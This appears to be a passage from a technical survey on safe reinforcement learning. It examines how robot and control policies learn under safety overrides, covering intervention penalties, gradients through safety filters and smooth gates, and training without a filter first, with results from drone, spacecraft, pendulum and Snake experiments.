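Continuing the original training for another 3 million samples helped less than retraining, probably because retraining concentrated on the situations in which the network was making mistakes. However, the rover was already competent, so retraining corrected its remaining mistakes and did not test whether a policy can learn at a low acceptance rate.

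The insulin controller for an artificial pancreas started from a worse position because Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped its training early. In all 1,000 test runs, it eventually proposed a dose that would have triggered the fallback, which switches the pump off. After 61 updates, it did so in none of them, and its average return rose from 824 to 2,402. The undertrained controller lasted 217 steps on average before its first such proposal, so it too had plenty of accepted actions.

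Phan and colleagues compared labels more directly on an inverted pendulum, a pole the controller must keep upright. One version replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's and trained on the replacement. The other penalised the proposed action, ended the training episode and used the fallback only to bring the system to a safe stop. After a million training steps, the version trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, typically within about 15 steps. The penalised version completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. The result was the same for an on-policy and an off-policy algorithm.

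The test shows that training only on executed actions can leave a policy unable to distinguish its dangerous proposals from its safe ones. Each run ended at the first unrecoverable proposal, so the test didn't measure how well the first version would have done with its fallback still in place. The two versions also differed in the penalty and in when episodes ended, so the label may not explain the whole difference in results.

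### Penalties for being overridden

A designer without a simulator can still subtract a fixed penalty, c, from the reward whenever the override rejects a proposal. In the one-decision problem, this lowers the fallback's return from q_b to q_b − c, and the gradient becomes

∇J = Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) (q(a) − q_b + c), summed over the accepted actions

Penalizing each rejected action by c makes every accepted action look better by c in comparison. In the earlier example, with c = 20, a rejected dash earns −15 instead of 5, and the policy's average return falls to −14.56.

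| Action | Probability | Push on the logit, no penalty | Push on the logit, penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful turn | 0.01 | +0.050 | +0.246 |
| Detour | 0.01 | −0.010 | +0.186 |
| Dash | 0.98 | −0.039 | −0.431 |

The push away from the dash is 11 times stronger. The penalty also makes the detour more probable for a while, until the policy's average return rises above 4. But the penalty doesn't remove the factor p. If the policy proposed the turn with probability 0.0001, an equally strong push towards the turn would require a penalty of about 2,450.

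#### When the optimum survives

Under a perfect filter, penalizing a policy for being overridden doesn't change the best achievable return. Suppose the best policy sometimes proposes an unsafe action that the filter replaces with a safe one. Another policy could propose the safe action directly, which the filter would leave unchanged, and get the same outcome without the penalty. The best return with penalties is therefore at least as high as the best return without them, and it can't be higher because penalties only subtract.

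The argument fails if even the best policy can't avoid interventions. Suppose a state-based rule takes over whenever wind blows the drone near a building. A skilled drone gets a return of 80 for a delivery through the narrow street, with five interventions on average, and 40 for the ring road, with one. These returns already include the delays. A penalty of c per intervention changes them to 80 − 5c for the street and 40 − c for the ring road. Above c = 10, the drone does better on the ring road, although this halves its return before the penalty. Above c = 40, its best choice is to stay on the ground, for a return of 0.

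A smaller penalty can also make a beginner too cautious, even if it leaves the best policy unchanged. At c = 3, a skilled drone earns 65 on the street and 37 on the ring road. But suppose a beginner needs 30 interventions to get through the street and earns 55 there before penalties. The penalties reduce that to −35, so training steers the drone to the ring road and it stops practising the street. Without the penalties, it would have kept using the street, because 55 is more than the 40 it would earn on the ring road.

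Fixed penalties have given mixed results. Daneshmand and colleagues adapted two earlier methods that credit the proposed action. One of them also subtracts a penalty on every overridden step. On HalfCheetah, the average reward was 1,500 without a penalty, 3,415 with a penalty of 1 and 4,427 with a penalty of 3. On Go1, it was 2,895 without a penalty and between 1,977 and 2,513 with penalties of 0.3 to 3. Neither method worked on Ant at any setting. The number of falls varied greatly between runs, so these averages are rough.

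#### Ending the episode

When SAILR, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, overrides the learner, it applies a penalty and ends the training episode, much like the successful pendulum version. The backup policy still brings the system to safety, but the learner gets no credit for any reward the backup earns, so a good backup can't make rejected proposals look attractive.

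The penalty for being overridden must be large enough to make it worse than continuing to fly. Suppose the drone receives a reward of −1 every second, and a policy early in training has an expected return of −60 from a full flight. If an intervention ends the episode with a penalty of 10, being overridden gives a better return, and training will make it more frequent. With a penalty of 100, continuing to fly gives the better return.

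#### Learning to avoid the override itself

Algorithms differ in how they respond to an override, even without an explicit penalty. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what common algorithms learn in the long run when the executed action can differ from the chosen one. Some ignore the modifications entirely, while others learn, to varying degrees, to avoid those that reduce their reward.

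What a policy learns from an overridden step also depends on whether the step is labelled with the proposed or the executed action. A learner that credits executed actions can estimate what each action does without learning that the override exists. One that credits proposed actions learns which proposals lead to an intervention, and a penalty for interventions gives it a further reason to avoid those proposals. This is useful if the only way to avoid an intervention is to fly more safely. But if the drone's obstacle detector works poorly in fog, flying into fog also reduces interventions, and the same training signal will reward it.

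## Can a policy be trained through the override rule itself?

A policy can learn about the override from experience, but an engineer who wrote the override rule can also give its formula to the learning algorithm. If the formula gives the change in the executed action for a small change in the proposed action, the algorithm can include that relationship in the policy gradient.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of setting up the training. In *safe environment* reinforcement learning, the override belongs to the environment. The policy's action is the proposed action a, and the critic estimates the value of proposing it. In *safe policy* reinforcement learning, the override is the last layer of the policy. The policy's action is then the executed action ã, and the critic estimates the value of carrying it out. If the policy always proposes the same action in a given state, the chain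 rule gives the effect of a parameter θ on that value:

effect of θ = (effect of θ on a) × (effect of a on ã) × (slope of the critic at ã)

The middle factor comes from the override rule. When actions have several components, it is a matrix of derivatives called the *Jacobian*. Training through the rule means calculating this factor, which helps only if the factor isn't zero where the policy needs to improve.

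### Hard switches

With a hard switch, the middle factor is 1 when the override accepts the proposal and 0 when the fallback acts, so knowing the formula adds nothing on overridden steps.

The derivative also leaves out the sudden drop in return at the threshold. Suppose the drone earns 10 points per metre per second of speed, and the override replaces any speed above 1 metre per second with hovering, which earns 4 points. The return rises to 10 at the threshold, then drops to 4. If the policy's proposed speeds follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, half of them pass. The slope is 10 for those and 0 for the rest. *Automatic differentiation*, the standard technique for computing derivatives through a program, therefore gives an average slope of 5, and the update raises the mean speed.

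This is the wrong direction. A higher mean pushes some proposals over the threshold, and each of those loses 6 points. The probability density at the threshold is about 3.99, so the rate of loss is 6 × 3.99 ≈ 23.9. The true slope is therefore 5 − 23.9 = −18.9, which means the policy should slow down.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) showed that jumps bias gradients computed from derivatives but not gradients estimated from sampled returns. Its simplest example is a step from 0 to 1 that is flat on both sides. Every sampled derivative is 0, so the estimated gradient is always 0, even though the gradient of the expected return is not. The ordinary policy gradient avoids this bias because it uses only the returns and the probabilities of the proposals.

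Replacing the jump with a steep ramp may not help. If the drop from 10 to 4 is spread over 0.001 metres per second, the slope there is −6,000, but only about 0.4% of proposals land on the ramp. In two out of three batches of 100, none do, and the estimate is then the same as with the jump. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*.

It is less clear how much this bias matters in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, asked whether it is the main obstacle. They propose a lightweight test for switching to a different type of gradient estimate in regions that are not smooth. But on robot-control tasks, they got strong results from a method that controls the variance at each step without looking for jumps.

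Another option is to measure the jump. In *Flipping the Coins*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained physical simulators that contain hard switches, such as a power line that disconnects when overloaded. Their method, EventFlip, reruns the simulation from a moment when a switch was close to its threshold, with the switch set the other way, and continues to the end. It multiplies the difference in outcome by the effect of the parameters on the chance of switching, then adds the result to the ordinary derivative. In the drone example, the added term would be the −23.9.

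In a simulated power grid, the ordinary derivative was exactly zero, so training on it left the error at its initial 0.181. EventFlip reduced the error to 0.067. Gao and colleagues did not test safety overrides, where setting the switch the other way can mean executing a rejected action. Executing that action would require a simulator, as in the retraining method of Phan and colleagues.

Measuring the jump would also do little to help a policy that is far from acceptable. If the drone's mean proposal were 2 metres per second, ten standard deviations above the threshold, practically no proposals would come near the threshold. The true slope would then be almost zero, so even a perfect estimate of it would not help.

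### Smooth gates

A *smooth gate* blends the two actions instead of choosing between them. In AutoSafe, the method of Cao and colleagues, the executed action is

ã = (1 − λ) a + λ a_fallback

The weight λ depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

λ = (exp(k(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(k) − 1)

The sharpness k determines how late the fallback comes in. Halfway to the boundary, λ is 0.38 for k = 1 and 0.08 for k = 5. The algorithm learns k together with the policy.

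The derivative of ã with respect to a is now 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.9 a tenth of the learning signal still reaches the policy. The blend also shrinks random variation in the proposals by the same factor, so exploratory actions vary less near the boundary. At the boundary, AutoSafe keeps a hard trigger that sets λ to 1, so the gradient with respect to the proposal is still zero there. The gate makes the system less likely to reach the boundary.

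AutoSafe needs the hard trigger because blending a safe action with an unsafe one, or even with another safe one, can produce an unsafe action. For example, if the policy proposes passing a tower on the right and the fallback would pass it on the left, the average of the two actions may steer straight into the tower. Cao and colleagues tested an older blending method that does not enforce safety. It averaged about 47,000 violations in a task with a simulated four-rotor drone, while AutoSafe had none.

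A CartPole experiment compared the smooth gate with a hard switch. The fallback moved the cart towards the centre of the track, while the policy's target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre. With the targets at 0.1 and 0.2 metres, the hard switch's intervention rate fell at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. At the same time, the critic's error rose sharply and the policy stopped improving. With the smooth gate, the fallback's weight kept falling.

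This looks much like a stall caused by an override. Cao and colleagues attribute it to a critic that had to extrapolate, which Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tried to prevent with extra critics. But the test does not isolate the effect of the missing gradient, because the gate also acts earlier and changes which states the cart visits. The test also does not show whether a skilled policy could have kept the cart at 0.2 metres without triggering the hard switch.

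The main experiments used SAC in four simulated tasks, with five runs each. Higher returns are better.

| Task | No override | Hard switch | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 478.6 | 384.5 | 477.7 |
| Insulin control | −155.0 | −124.0 | −131.2 |
| Four-rotor drone | 0.6 | 17.5 | 740.8 |
| Four-legged robot | 601.5 | 1,880.5 | 2,015.2 |

The hard switch gave a higher return than no override in three of the four tasks, so it did not generally hold learning back. AutoSafe did far better than the hard switch on the drone, but SAC without an override failed there too, so the hard switch can't be the only reason for the failure. Part of AutoSafe's success may come from a fallback that guides the drone long before it is in danger. On the four-legged robot, the difference between the hard switch and AutoSafe is small compared with the variation between runs.

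#### When the deployed switch is hard

A policy trained with a smooth gate also needs the gate in deployment. Suppose a drone's fallback is to hover, λ is 0.5 at some distance from a wall, and the best speed there is 1 metre per second. The policy learns to propose 2 metres per second because the gate halves it. If an engineer then replaces the gate with a hard switch, the drone will either fly at 2 metres per second or stop. AutoSafe avoids this by treating the gate as a permanent part of the policy.

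A policy's training can also limit the choice of override rule. *PROOF* (2026) describes a walking robot with a gate that shuts off information from its camera when the images are corrupted. The robot's control network had only received this information in full or not at all. Partial values would have required further training, so the designers chose a hard gate.

A *straight-through estimator* keeps the hard switch when the system runs but uses the derivative of a smooth gate for the update. The system then behaves the same in training and deployment, but the gradient is computed from a different rule than the one it runs. Gao and colleagues tested this method and ordinary smooth gates on three simulators, always using hard switches in the final test. The straight-through estimator hardly improved on the untrained model in any of them. Smooth gates worked well for a detonation wave, reducing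 the error in its speed from 13.6% to 0.15%, but failed on a model of brain tissue. On that model, both methods overestimated the gradient by a factor of at least 10,000.

### Correction to the nearest safe action

A filter that corrects actions seems more promising, because the executed action usually still depends on the proposal. Let u₁ be the drone's speed towards a wall and u₂ its speed along the wall, and suppose an action is safe if u₁ is at most 1. The filter changes the proposal (3, 2) to (1, 2). A small change in u₂ passes through unaltered, but a small change in u₁ has no effect, so the Jacobian is

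diag(0, 1)

a matrix with 0 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose the value of an executed action is −u₁² − (u₂ − 2.5)², so the best action is (0, 2.5). At (1, 2), the slope of this value is −2 for u₁ and 1 for u₂, so the drone should fly more slowly towards the wall and slightly faster along it. Multiplying by the Jacobian changes the slope for u₁ to 0 and leaves the slope for u₂ at 1. Training therefore moves the proposal to (3, 2.5) and stops there. The drone keeps flying at (1, 2.5), with a value of −1, although the filter would have allowed the best action, with a value of 0.

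The underlying cause is action aliasing. The filter corrects (1.5, 2), (3, 2) and (10, 2) to the same action, so they all have the same outcome. This affects the two training set-ups differently.

- With the override in the environment, an accurate critic assigns the same value, −1.25, to all three proposals. Markgraf and colleagues call this a *flat-lining critic*.
- With the override in the policy, the critic does have a slope of −2 at the executed action, but the Jacobian multiplies it by zero. This is the *zero-gradient problem*.

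With a perfect critic, both set-ups give the same gradient. Errors in a real critic can make flat-lining less of a problem, but they can't compensate for the exact zero in the Jacobian. Training through the rule can therefore make aliasing worse.

The problem is worse at corners. If u₂ must also be at most 1, the filter changes (3, 2) to (1, 1) and every entry in the Jacobian is zero. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a navigation task, in which a policy trained through the filter for 50 updates got stuck at such a corner.

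*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) proposes a method that does not need the Jacobian. It uses the Frank–Wolfe technique to look for a better action inside the allowed set, then trains the network to reproduce that action. In the example, the target might be (0.8, 2.1), which would lower the proposed u₁ from 3 even though the filter's derivative is zero.

### The correct gradient

Gros and colleagues worked out how to calculate the gradient through such a filter. When the boundary is flat, the Jacobian is

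M = N Nᵀ

where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along the directions that the active constraints leave free. In the example, only movement along the wall is free, so N is the column (0, 1) and M is diag(0, 1). Curved boundaries require an extra factor for the curvature.

Leaving M out generally biases the gradient. Suppose one parameter raises both components of the proposal equally. The true slope is 1, because only the change in u₂ reaches the motors. Without M, the calculation gives −2 + 1 = −1, and the update goes the wrong way. Here that update would bring u₁ closer to the safe set, which might help later, but it doesn't follow the gradient of the return.

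Policies that choose actions at random have a different problem. The policy gradient includes the logarithm of an action's probability density, but the executed actions no longer have an ordinary density because the filter moves a whole range of proposals to the same point on the boundary. Gros and colleagues proved that the algorithm can use the probability of the *proposed* action together with the advantage of the *executed* one. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased and does not contain the Jacobian.

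### Algorithms for which the choice makes no difference

Markgraf and colleagues proved that both set-ups have the same optimal value, in line with the optimality theorem for perfect filters. The choice of set-up therefore doesn't limit how good the best policy can be.

Their more practical result concerns algorithms such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), which use random policies and a critic that estimates the value of states but not of actions. The update needs the probability of the proposed action and an estimate of the advantage. The algorithm calculates the advantage from the rewards and the values of the states visited, roughly

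reward + γV(next state) − V(current state)

These quantities are the same whether the engineer counts the filter as part of the environment or part of the policy. If both versions start with the same parameters and settings, all their updates are identical.

For this common class of algorithms, training through the rule changes nothing. In all four of Markgraf and colleagues' tasks, A2C had exactly the same average return and number of corrections with either set-up. Their proof does not cover PPO, which modifies the policy gradient. Its reasoning still seems to apply if PPO uses the probability of the proposed action, since PPO's critic also evaluates only states.

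The set-ups do differ for algorithms with deterministic policies and critics that evaluate actions. TD3, a widely used off-policy algorithm of this type, trains its policy by following the slope of its critic, so either the flat critic or the zero-gradient problem affects it directly, depending on the set-up.

### Penalties proportional to the correction

A fixed penalty for each override makes (1.1, 2) and (3, 2) equally costly, so it creates no slope between them. Markgraf and colleagues instead use a penalty that grows with the correction:

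penalty = w × (distance between proposed and executed action)²

For the proposal (3, 2), the distance is 2, so with w = 0.5 the penalty is 2. The penalty also adds a slope of −2 in u₁, which pulls the proposal back towards the safe set.

When the override is part of the environment, the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward. The critic then predicts future corrections as well as the current one. If flying at the speed limit now leads to more corrections later, the critic can also assign higher values to lower speeds that are already safe.

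When the override is part of the policy, adding a penalty to the reward does not remove the zero from the Jacobian. Earlier researchers therefore added the squared distance to the policy's training loss, bypassing the critic. This extra loss penalizes only the current correction, and its gradient shrinks near the boundary. With w = 0.5 and an update step of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance. After 50 updates, the extra loss reduces u₁ from 3 to 1.01, which is still just outside the safe set.

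Markgraf and colleagues address this with a second critic, the *penalty critic*, which estimates the discounted sum of future penalties for each proposal. The policy follows the usual gradient through the filter, minus the gradient of the penalty critic. The penalty term does not pass through the filter's Jacobian, so it can pull proposals into the interior of the safe set.

#### Results with TD3

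Markgraf and colleagues tested these methods on four simulated tasks. In the first, the policy had to balance a pendulum, and in the second, a drone with two rotors. In the third, a robot had to find a short path to a goal with at least one obstacle in the way. In the fourth, the policy controlled a battery and a heat pump to keep a house comfortable at low cost. They trained each version seven times and tried four values of w between 0.1 and 2. The table gives average returns, using the best w for each method.

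| Task | Override in environment | With penalty | Override in policy | With extra loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| House energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, training through the filter gave clearly worse returns in three of the four tasks, partly because several runs failed to converge. This fits the prediction that the zero-gradient problem is more harmful than a flat-lining critic. Both remedies helped in all four tasks. The penalty critic did better where the best actions tend to lie well inside the safe set, as in balancing, and the extra loss did better in navigation, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles.

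In the researchers' statistical tests, at least one of the remedies for training through the filter always matched or beat the penalty in the environment. But training through the filter had two remedies and eight settings in this comparison, while the penalty in the environment was a single remedy with four settings. The returns also varied widely, and on the drone the penalty did slightly better on average.

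Training through the filter also took about 4 to 12 times as long for the same number of steps, because the software had to differentiate an optimisation problem at each update. In a fast simulator, an engineer could use the extra time to collect more experience instead.

#### Penalties that rescued or ruined training

The most striking result was with A2C on the pendulum. Without a remedy, the finished policy needed about 170 corrections per episode and had an average return of −177. When the extra loss was applied to the centre of the policy's distribution of proposals, with w = 2, the finished policy needed about 12 corrections per episode and had an average return of −7.

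This passes the first check for gridlock, because the same filter accepted far more of the actions of a more skilled policy. Markgraf and colleagues do not report how A2C performed without the filter, so we can't make the second check. Still, the result shows that a policy can stay poor under heavy correction even when the same algorithm can learn a better one.

Larger penalties sometimes lowered returns. On the pendulum, the return of TD3 with the override in the environment fell from −11.5 without a penalty to −45.5 at w = 2, although the finished policy needed no corrections. In navigation, A2C's return fell from −19.5 to −56.1 at w = 2, and it needed more corrections, about 100 per episode instead of 57. Under a perfect filter, penalties of this kind do not change the best achievable return, so these policies had learned badly for some other reason, such as a penalty that drowned out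 the reward.

### Derivatives of the simulator as well

Some simulators also provide the derivatives of the reward and the next state with respect to the executed action. A learning algorithm can then calculate much of the gradient directly instead of estimating it from sampled returns. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) combines one such algorithm, SHAC, with safety filters. SHAC has to differentiate through the filter to get the policy's gradient. The comparison algorithms, PPO and SAC, treated the filter as part of the environment.

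Whenever the nearest-action filter corrects a proposal, the rank of its Jacobian provably drops by at least one. The pendulum has only one control, so any correction removes the entire gradient. The table shows average returns over ten runs, excluding runs that never converged.

| Algorithm | Pendulum, no filter | Pendulum, with filter | Drone, no filter | Drone, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
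| SHAC | −8 | −8 | −157 | −333 |
| PPO | −596 | −10 | −1,710 | −402 |
| SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −1,046 | −338 |

On the drone, the same filter helped PPO and SAC but made SHAC worse, as expected if the missing direction in the Jacobian matters. Some SHAC runs learned very slowly or stalled. On the pendulum, two of the ten SHAC runs with the filter got stuck, compared with one without it. That difference is expected from the mathematics but too small to mean much. When Walter and colleagues added the squared correction to the loss, SHAC performed about as well with the filter as without it.

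Putting the override in the environment also has risks, as SAC's collapse on the pendulum shows. Walter and colleagues attribute the collapse to SAC's use of the probability of the chosen action, which is misleading when the filter executes a different action.

They also tested the *ray mask*, a filter that avoids aliasing by moving every action towards the centre of the safe set in proportion to its distance from it. If the motors allow speeds from −4 to 4 and the safe range is −1 to 1, the ray mask divides every proposal by 4. Proposals of 2 and 3 become 0.5 and 0.75, so they have different outcomes, and the policy receives a quarter of the gradient. The ray mask also changes safe proposals, turning 1 into 0.25, but it can still produce every safe action, so the best safe policy remains available.

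With the ray mask, SHAC's return on the drone was −251, better than with the nearest-action filter but still worse than without a filter. In a house energy task, switching from the nearest-action filter to the ray mask improved SHAC's return from −89,167 to −8,793 but lowered PPO's from −2,293 to −339,006. Walter and colleagues suggest that PPO learned too slowly because the ray mask shrinks the effect of each change in the proposed action.

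The ray mask alters almost every action, so the acceptance rate p stays close to zero throughout training, however good the policy becomes. SHAC still learned under the mask because different proposed actions led to different outcomes.

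## Does training the policy on its own first avoid the stall?

An engineer can first train the policy without the override, either in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, or from recordings of a skilled human. The engineer then switches the override on and either deploys the policy or continues training it. By then the override should allow most of the policy's actions, so the slow start never happens.

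Solo training of this kind is fast because a crash lowers the reward far more than an override does. In the one-parameter model from earlier, raising p from 0.02 to 0.5 takes about 57/D time units, where D is how much more an accepted proposal earns than a rejected one. The careful turn and the detour earn 7 on average. With the override, a rejected dash earns the fallback's 5, so D is 2 and raising p takes about 28 time units. Without the override, the dash crashes and earns −100, so D is 107 and raising p takes about half a time unit.

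Training the policy on its own first avoids the stall only if the training reward penalizes the actions that the override forbids. Suppose the dash earns 12 when executed and crosses a restricted zone, which breaks the safety rule but doesn't damage the drone. D is then −5, and training the policy on its own lowers the acceptance rate.

### What solo training leaves out

Training the policy on its own involves unsafe exploration, which rules it out on most real hardware. Even in a simulator, the policy may never stop taking risks. In a grid task with lava, Pranger and Könighofer found that an agent trained without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. If that agent were the primary controller, an override would still have to intervene often.

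Training the policy on its own also leaves out the states that the fallback creates, which is why Huang and colleagues' robot arm failed. A drone trained only on uninterrupted flights down a street, for example, has not been trained to start from a hover halfway along it, with a crosswind and less battery than usual.

A third drawback arises when the override blocks the route the policy has learned to take. In the earlier example, the gap under the crane has the highest expected return of the drone's three routes, 88.1, so a policy trained alone learns to fly there, but a perfect filter blocks it. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most shields of this type intervene only when the agent is about to take an unsafe action. The drone therefore flies all the way to the crane and hovers there until its battery runs out, although the narrow street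 would have earned 80.

The engineer can prevent this by changing the reward. If a crash made the total return lower than −910, instead of −100, the gap would be worth less than the street, and the policy would learn to use the street before the engineer turned on the override. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns more generally that a policy filtered only at deployment "may never internalize safety".

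### Spacecraft that learned the speed limit alone

In the largest direct comparison, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with ten random seeds for each combination of task, algorithm, override and training method. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another one and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The override enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer and is about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

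The table shows PPO's results in the two-dimensional task, with an override that switches to a backup controller at the edge of a predefined safe region. The share of overridden steps is the average number of interventions divided by the average episode length.

| How the policy trained | Steps overridden in tests | Docked, override on | Docked, override off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60% | 60% | 47% |
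| Alone, with a penalty for violations | 0.1% | 67% | 68% |
| Under the override | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| Under the override, with a penalty for interventions | 0.2% | 88% | 89% |
| Under the override, learning from executed actions | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Solo training without a penalty for speeding gave an acceptance rate of 40%, because speeding had no negative consequences for the policy until the final approach. With the penalty, the rate was 99.9%, even though the policy had never encountered the override. This is good evidence that solo training can remove the conditions for gridlock if the reward includes the safety rule.

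The policies in the third row still had 69% of their steps overridden at the end of training, yet they docked more often than the policies trained alone. PPO can evidently learn at an acceptance rate of around 30%, far higher than the 2% in the earlier calculations.

Hamilton and colleagues rated training the policy alone with a penalty as the most effective method, but they judged the methods by tests without the override. With the override on, PPO policies that had trained under it with a penalty docked more often than those trained alone in six of eight comparisons. The margins ranged from 1 to 25 percentage points, and chance may explain much of the difference. In the two-dimensional task, four groups of policies trained alone with a penalty had success rates ranging from 68% to 93% when tested without an override, even though none of them had trained with one.

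A policy can obey a safety rule and still be corrected by the filter that enforces it. Another override in the study was a filter that made small corrections before the spacecraft reached the limit. With this filter off, policies trained without it but with a penalty for breaking the rules broke them on about 1 step per episode. With it on, the filter corrected 135 of 794 steps. The policies had learned from the penalty where the limit was, but not how early the filter would act. The corrections hardly changed the success rate.

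In the three-dimensional task, one filter altered every action of every policy. Policies trained without this filter but with a penalty docked in 80% of tests when it was off and 3% when it was on. Policies trained with the filter docked in 3% of tests when it was on and in none when it was off. The filter itself was the problem, because it interfered just as much with the policies that had learned to dock, so no amount of training without it would have helped. The failure still resembles gridlock, since the same algorithm learned the task when the spacecraft carried out the policy's proposed actions.

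SAC rarely docked under any training method. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this partly to reward values chosen for PPO, so the docking tasks provide little evidence about off-policy learning.

### A drone on a figure-eight

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used PPO to train a simulated four-rotor drone to follow a figure-eight. They tested every combination of three changes that engineers often make together: filtering the actions during training, penalising the size of each correction, and starting each episode in a state from which the filter can keep the drone safe.

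Filtering reduced constraint violations during training to nearly zero. The correction penalty raised the return and made the controls smoother. Safe starts made learning much faster and raised the final return. Combining all three gave the highest return. Another experiment compared this combination with solo training at different penalties. The maximum return is 250.

| How the policy trained | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
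|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Alone, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

The first policy's return fell by about 22 points when the filter was switched on. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the figure-eight extends slightly beyond the permitted area. The policy also kept pushing against the limits while the filter kept stopping it, which made the controls oscillate, a problem called *chattering*. A small penalty during solo training recovered about 10 of the 22 points, and training under the filter recovered about 4 more. Since returns varied by around 14 points between tests, the last three policies performed about equally well with the filter on.

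The filter's safety advantage during training was much clearer. When the policy trained without the filter, it broke a constraint on most steps, even with the penalty, which would have put a real drone in danger for most of its training.

Policies trained with filtering and safe starts needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200 than the policy trained alone without a penalty. But each step took about five times as long, because the filter had to solve an optimisation problem, so training the filtered policies took about twice as long overall. In a slower simulator that also ran the drone's own software, filtering added only about 14% to the time per step, so needing fewer steps would save more time there.

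Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew controllers trained in that second simulator on a real drone, five times each and always with the filter on. The average return, out of a possible 375, was 263.5 for solo training without a penalty, 311.7 for solo training with a penalty of 1 per violation, and 316.1 for training under the filter. As in simulation, the penalty removed most of the difference between solo training and training under the filter.

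*Guided by Guardrails* (2025) shows that a penalty is not always enough. A robot had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. SAC trained without a filter did not learn to reach the goal, and switching the filter on afterwards did not help. A version that received rewards based on the filter's safety function, but without the filter's interventions, also failed. An agent trained under the filter learned the task. Here the stall occurred during solo training, and the override helped prevent it.

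*CBF-RL* (2025) supports the older finding that a penalty reduces reliance on the override. It combined a filter with a reward term that discouraged interventions. The resulting policies could avoid obstacles and climb stairs without the filter, including on a real robot.

### Snakes with and without a shield

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, another older study, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. At each crossing, the shield calculated the risk of a collision over the next few steps and blocked corridors that were too dangerous. One set of agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates action values, and earned rewards for cutting off the other snake. Each agent then played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it.

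| How the agent trained | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

The agent trained alone did best without the shield. With the shield on, all four won about equally often, and the differences of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Solo training did not reduce final performance, although the shielded agents earned more reward while they were learning. The penalties did not fully replace experience of real collisions. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this was because the agent received the penalty for a choice that might cause a collision some steps later, which made the connection harder to learn.

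A simpler agent in the same study gave the opposite result. With the shield on during testing, it won 96 of 100 games if it had trained with the shield and only 54 if it had trained without it. This agent estimated value only from the distance to the next apple, so it could not learn to recognise a dangerous corridor. Crashes probably only distorted its estimate of the value of approaching an apple. Training without the shield can teach a policy to avoid unsafe actions only if the policy's inputs include what makes them unsafe.

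This shield acts before the agent chooses, so it never rejects a proposal. The experiment compares two ways of preparing an agent for a shield, but it does not test whether training a policy on its own first helps it overcome a low acceptance rate.

### A fixed policy under a fallback

In CALF-Wrapper, a method that Malaniya and colleagues propose, a pretrained policy's skill affects its share of control. The wrapper keeps a reference value, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. If the estimate for the current state exceeds the reference by a set margin, the policy acts and the estimate becomes the new reference. Otherwise, the fallback normally acts. The fallback also takes over whenever the system is in the goal region.

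In five of the six settings, the wrapper sometimes lets the policy act even when the critic's estimate has not risen enough. The probability of this starts at 100% and decays over the episode, averaging from 10% in the "guarded" setting to 95% in the "almost open" setting. In the sixth setting, "conservative", it is always zero.

Malaniya and colleagues tested policies saved at three stages of training, with low, medium and high returns. They ran each combination 100 times. The table gives the results for Pendulum, where the controller must bring a pendulum upright and hold it there. Each cell shows the average return, the share of steps under the fallback, and the share of episodes that ended in the goal region.

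| Setting | Low-return policy | Mid-return policy | High-return policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback only | −373 / 100% / 100% | −373 / 100% / 100% | −373 / 100% / 100% |
| Conservative | −372 / 99.5% / 100% | −254 / 92.0% / 100% | −215 / 88.3% / 100% |
| Guarded | −376 / 90.4% / 100% | −258 / 85.1% / 100% | −203 / 84.7% / 100% |
| Moderate | −527 / 69.9% / 99% | −387 / 68.8% / 99% | −215 / 76.8% / 100% |
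| Balanced | −675 / 55.5% / 72% | −482 / 56.1% / 94% | −220 / 73.5% / 100% |
| High | −889 / 32.3% / 12% | −592 / 34.5% / 44% | −274 / 66.7% / 92% |
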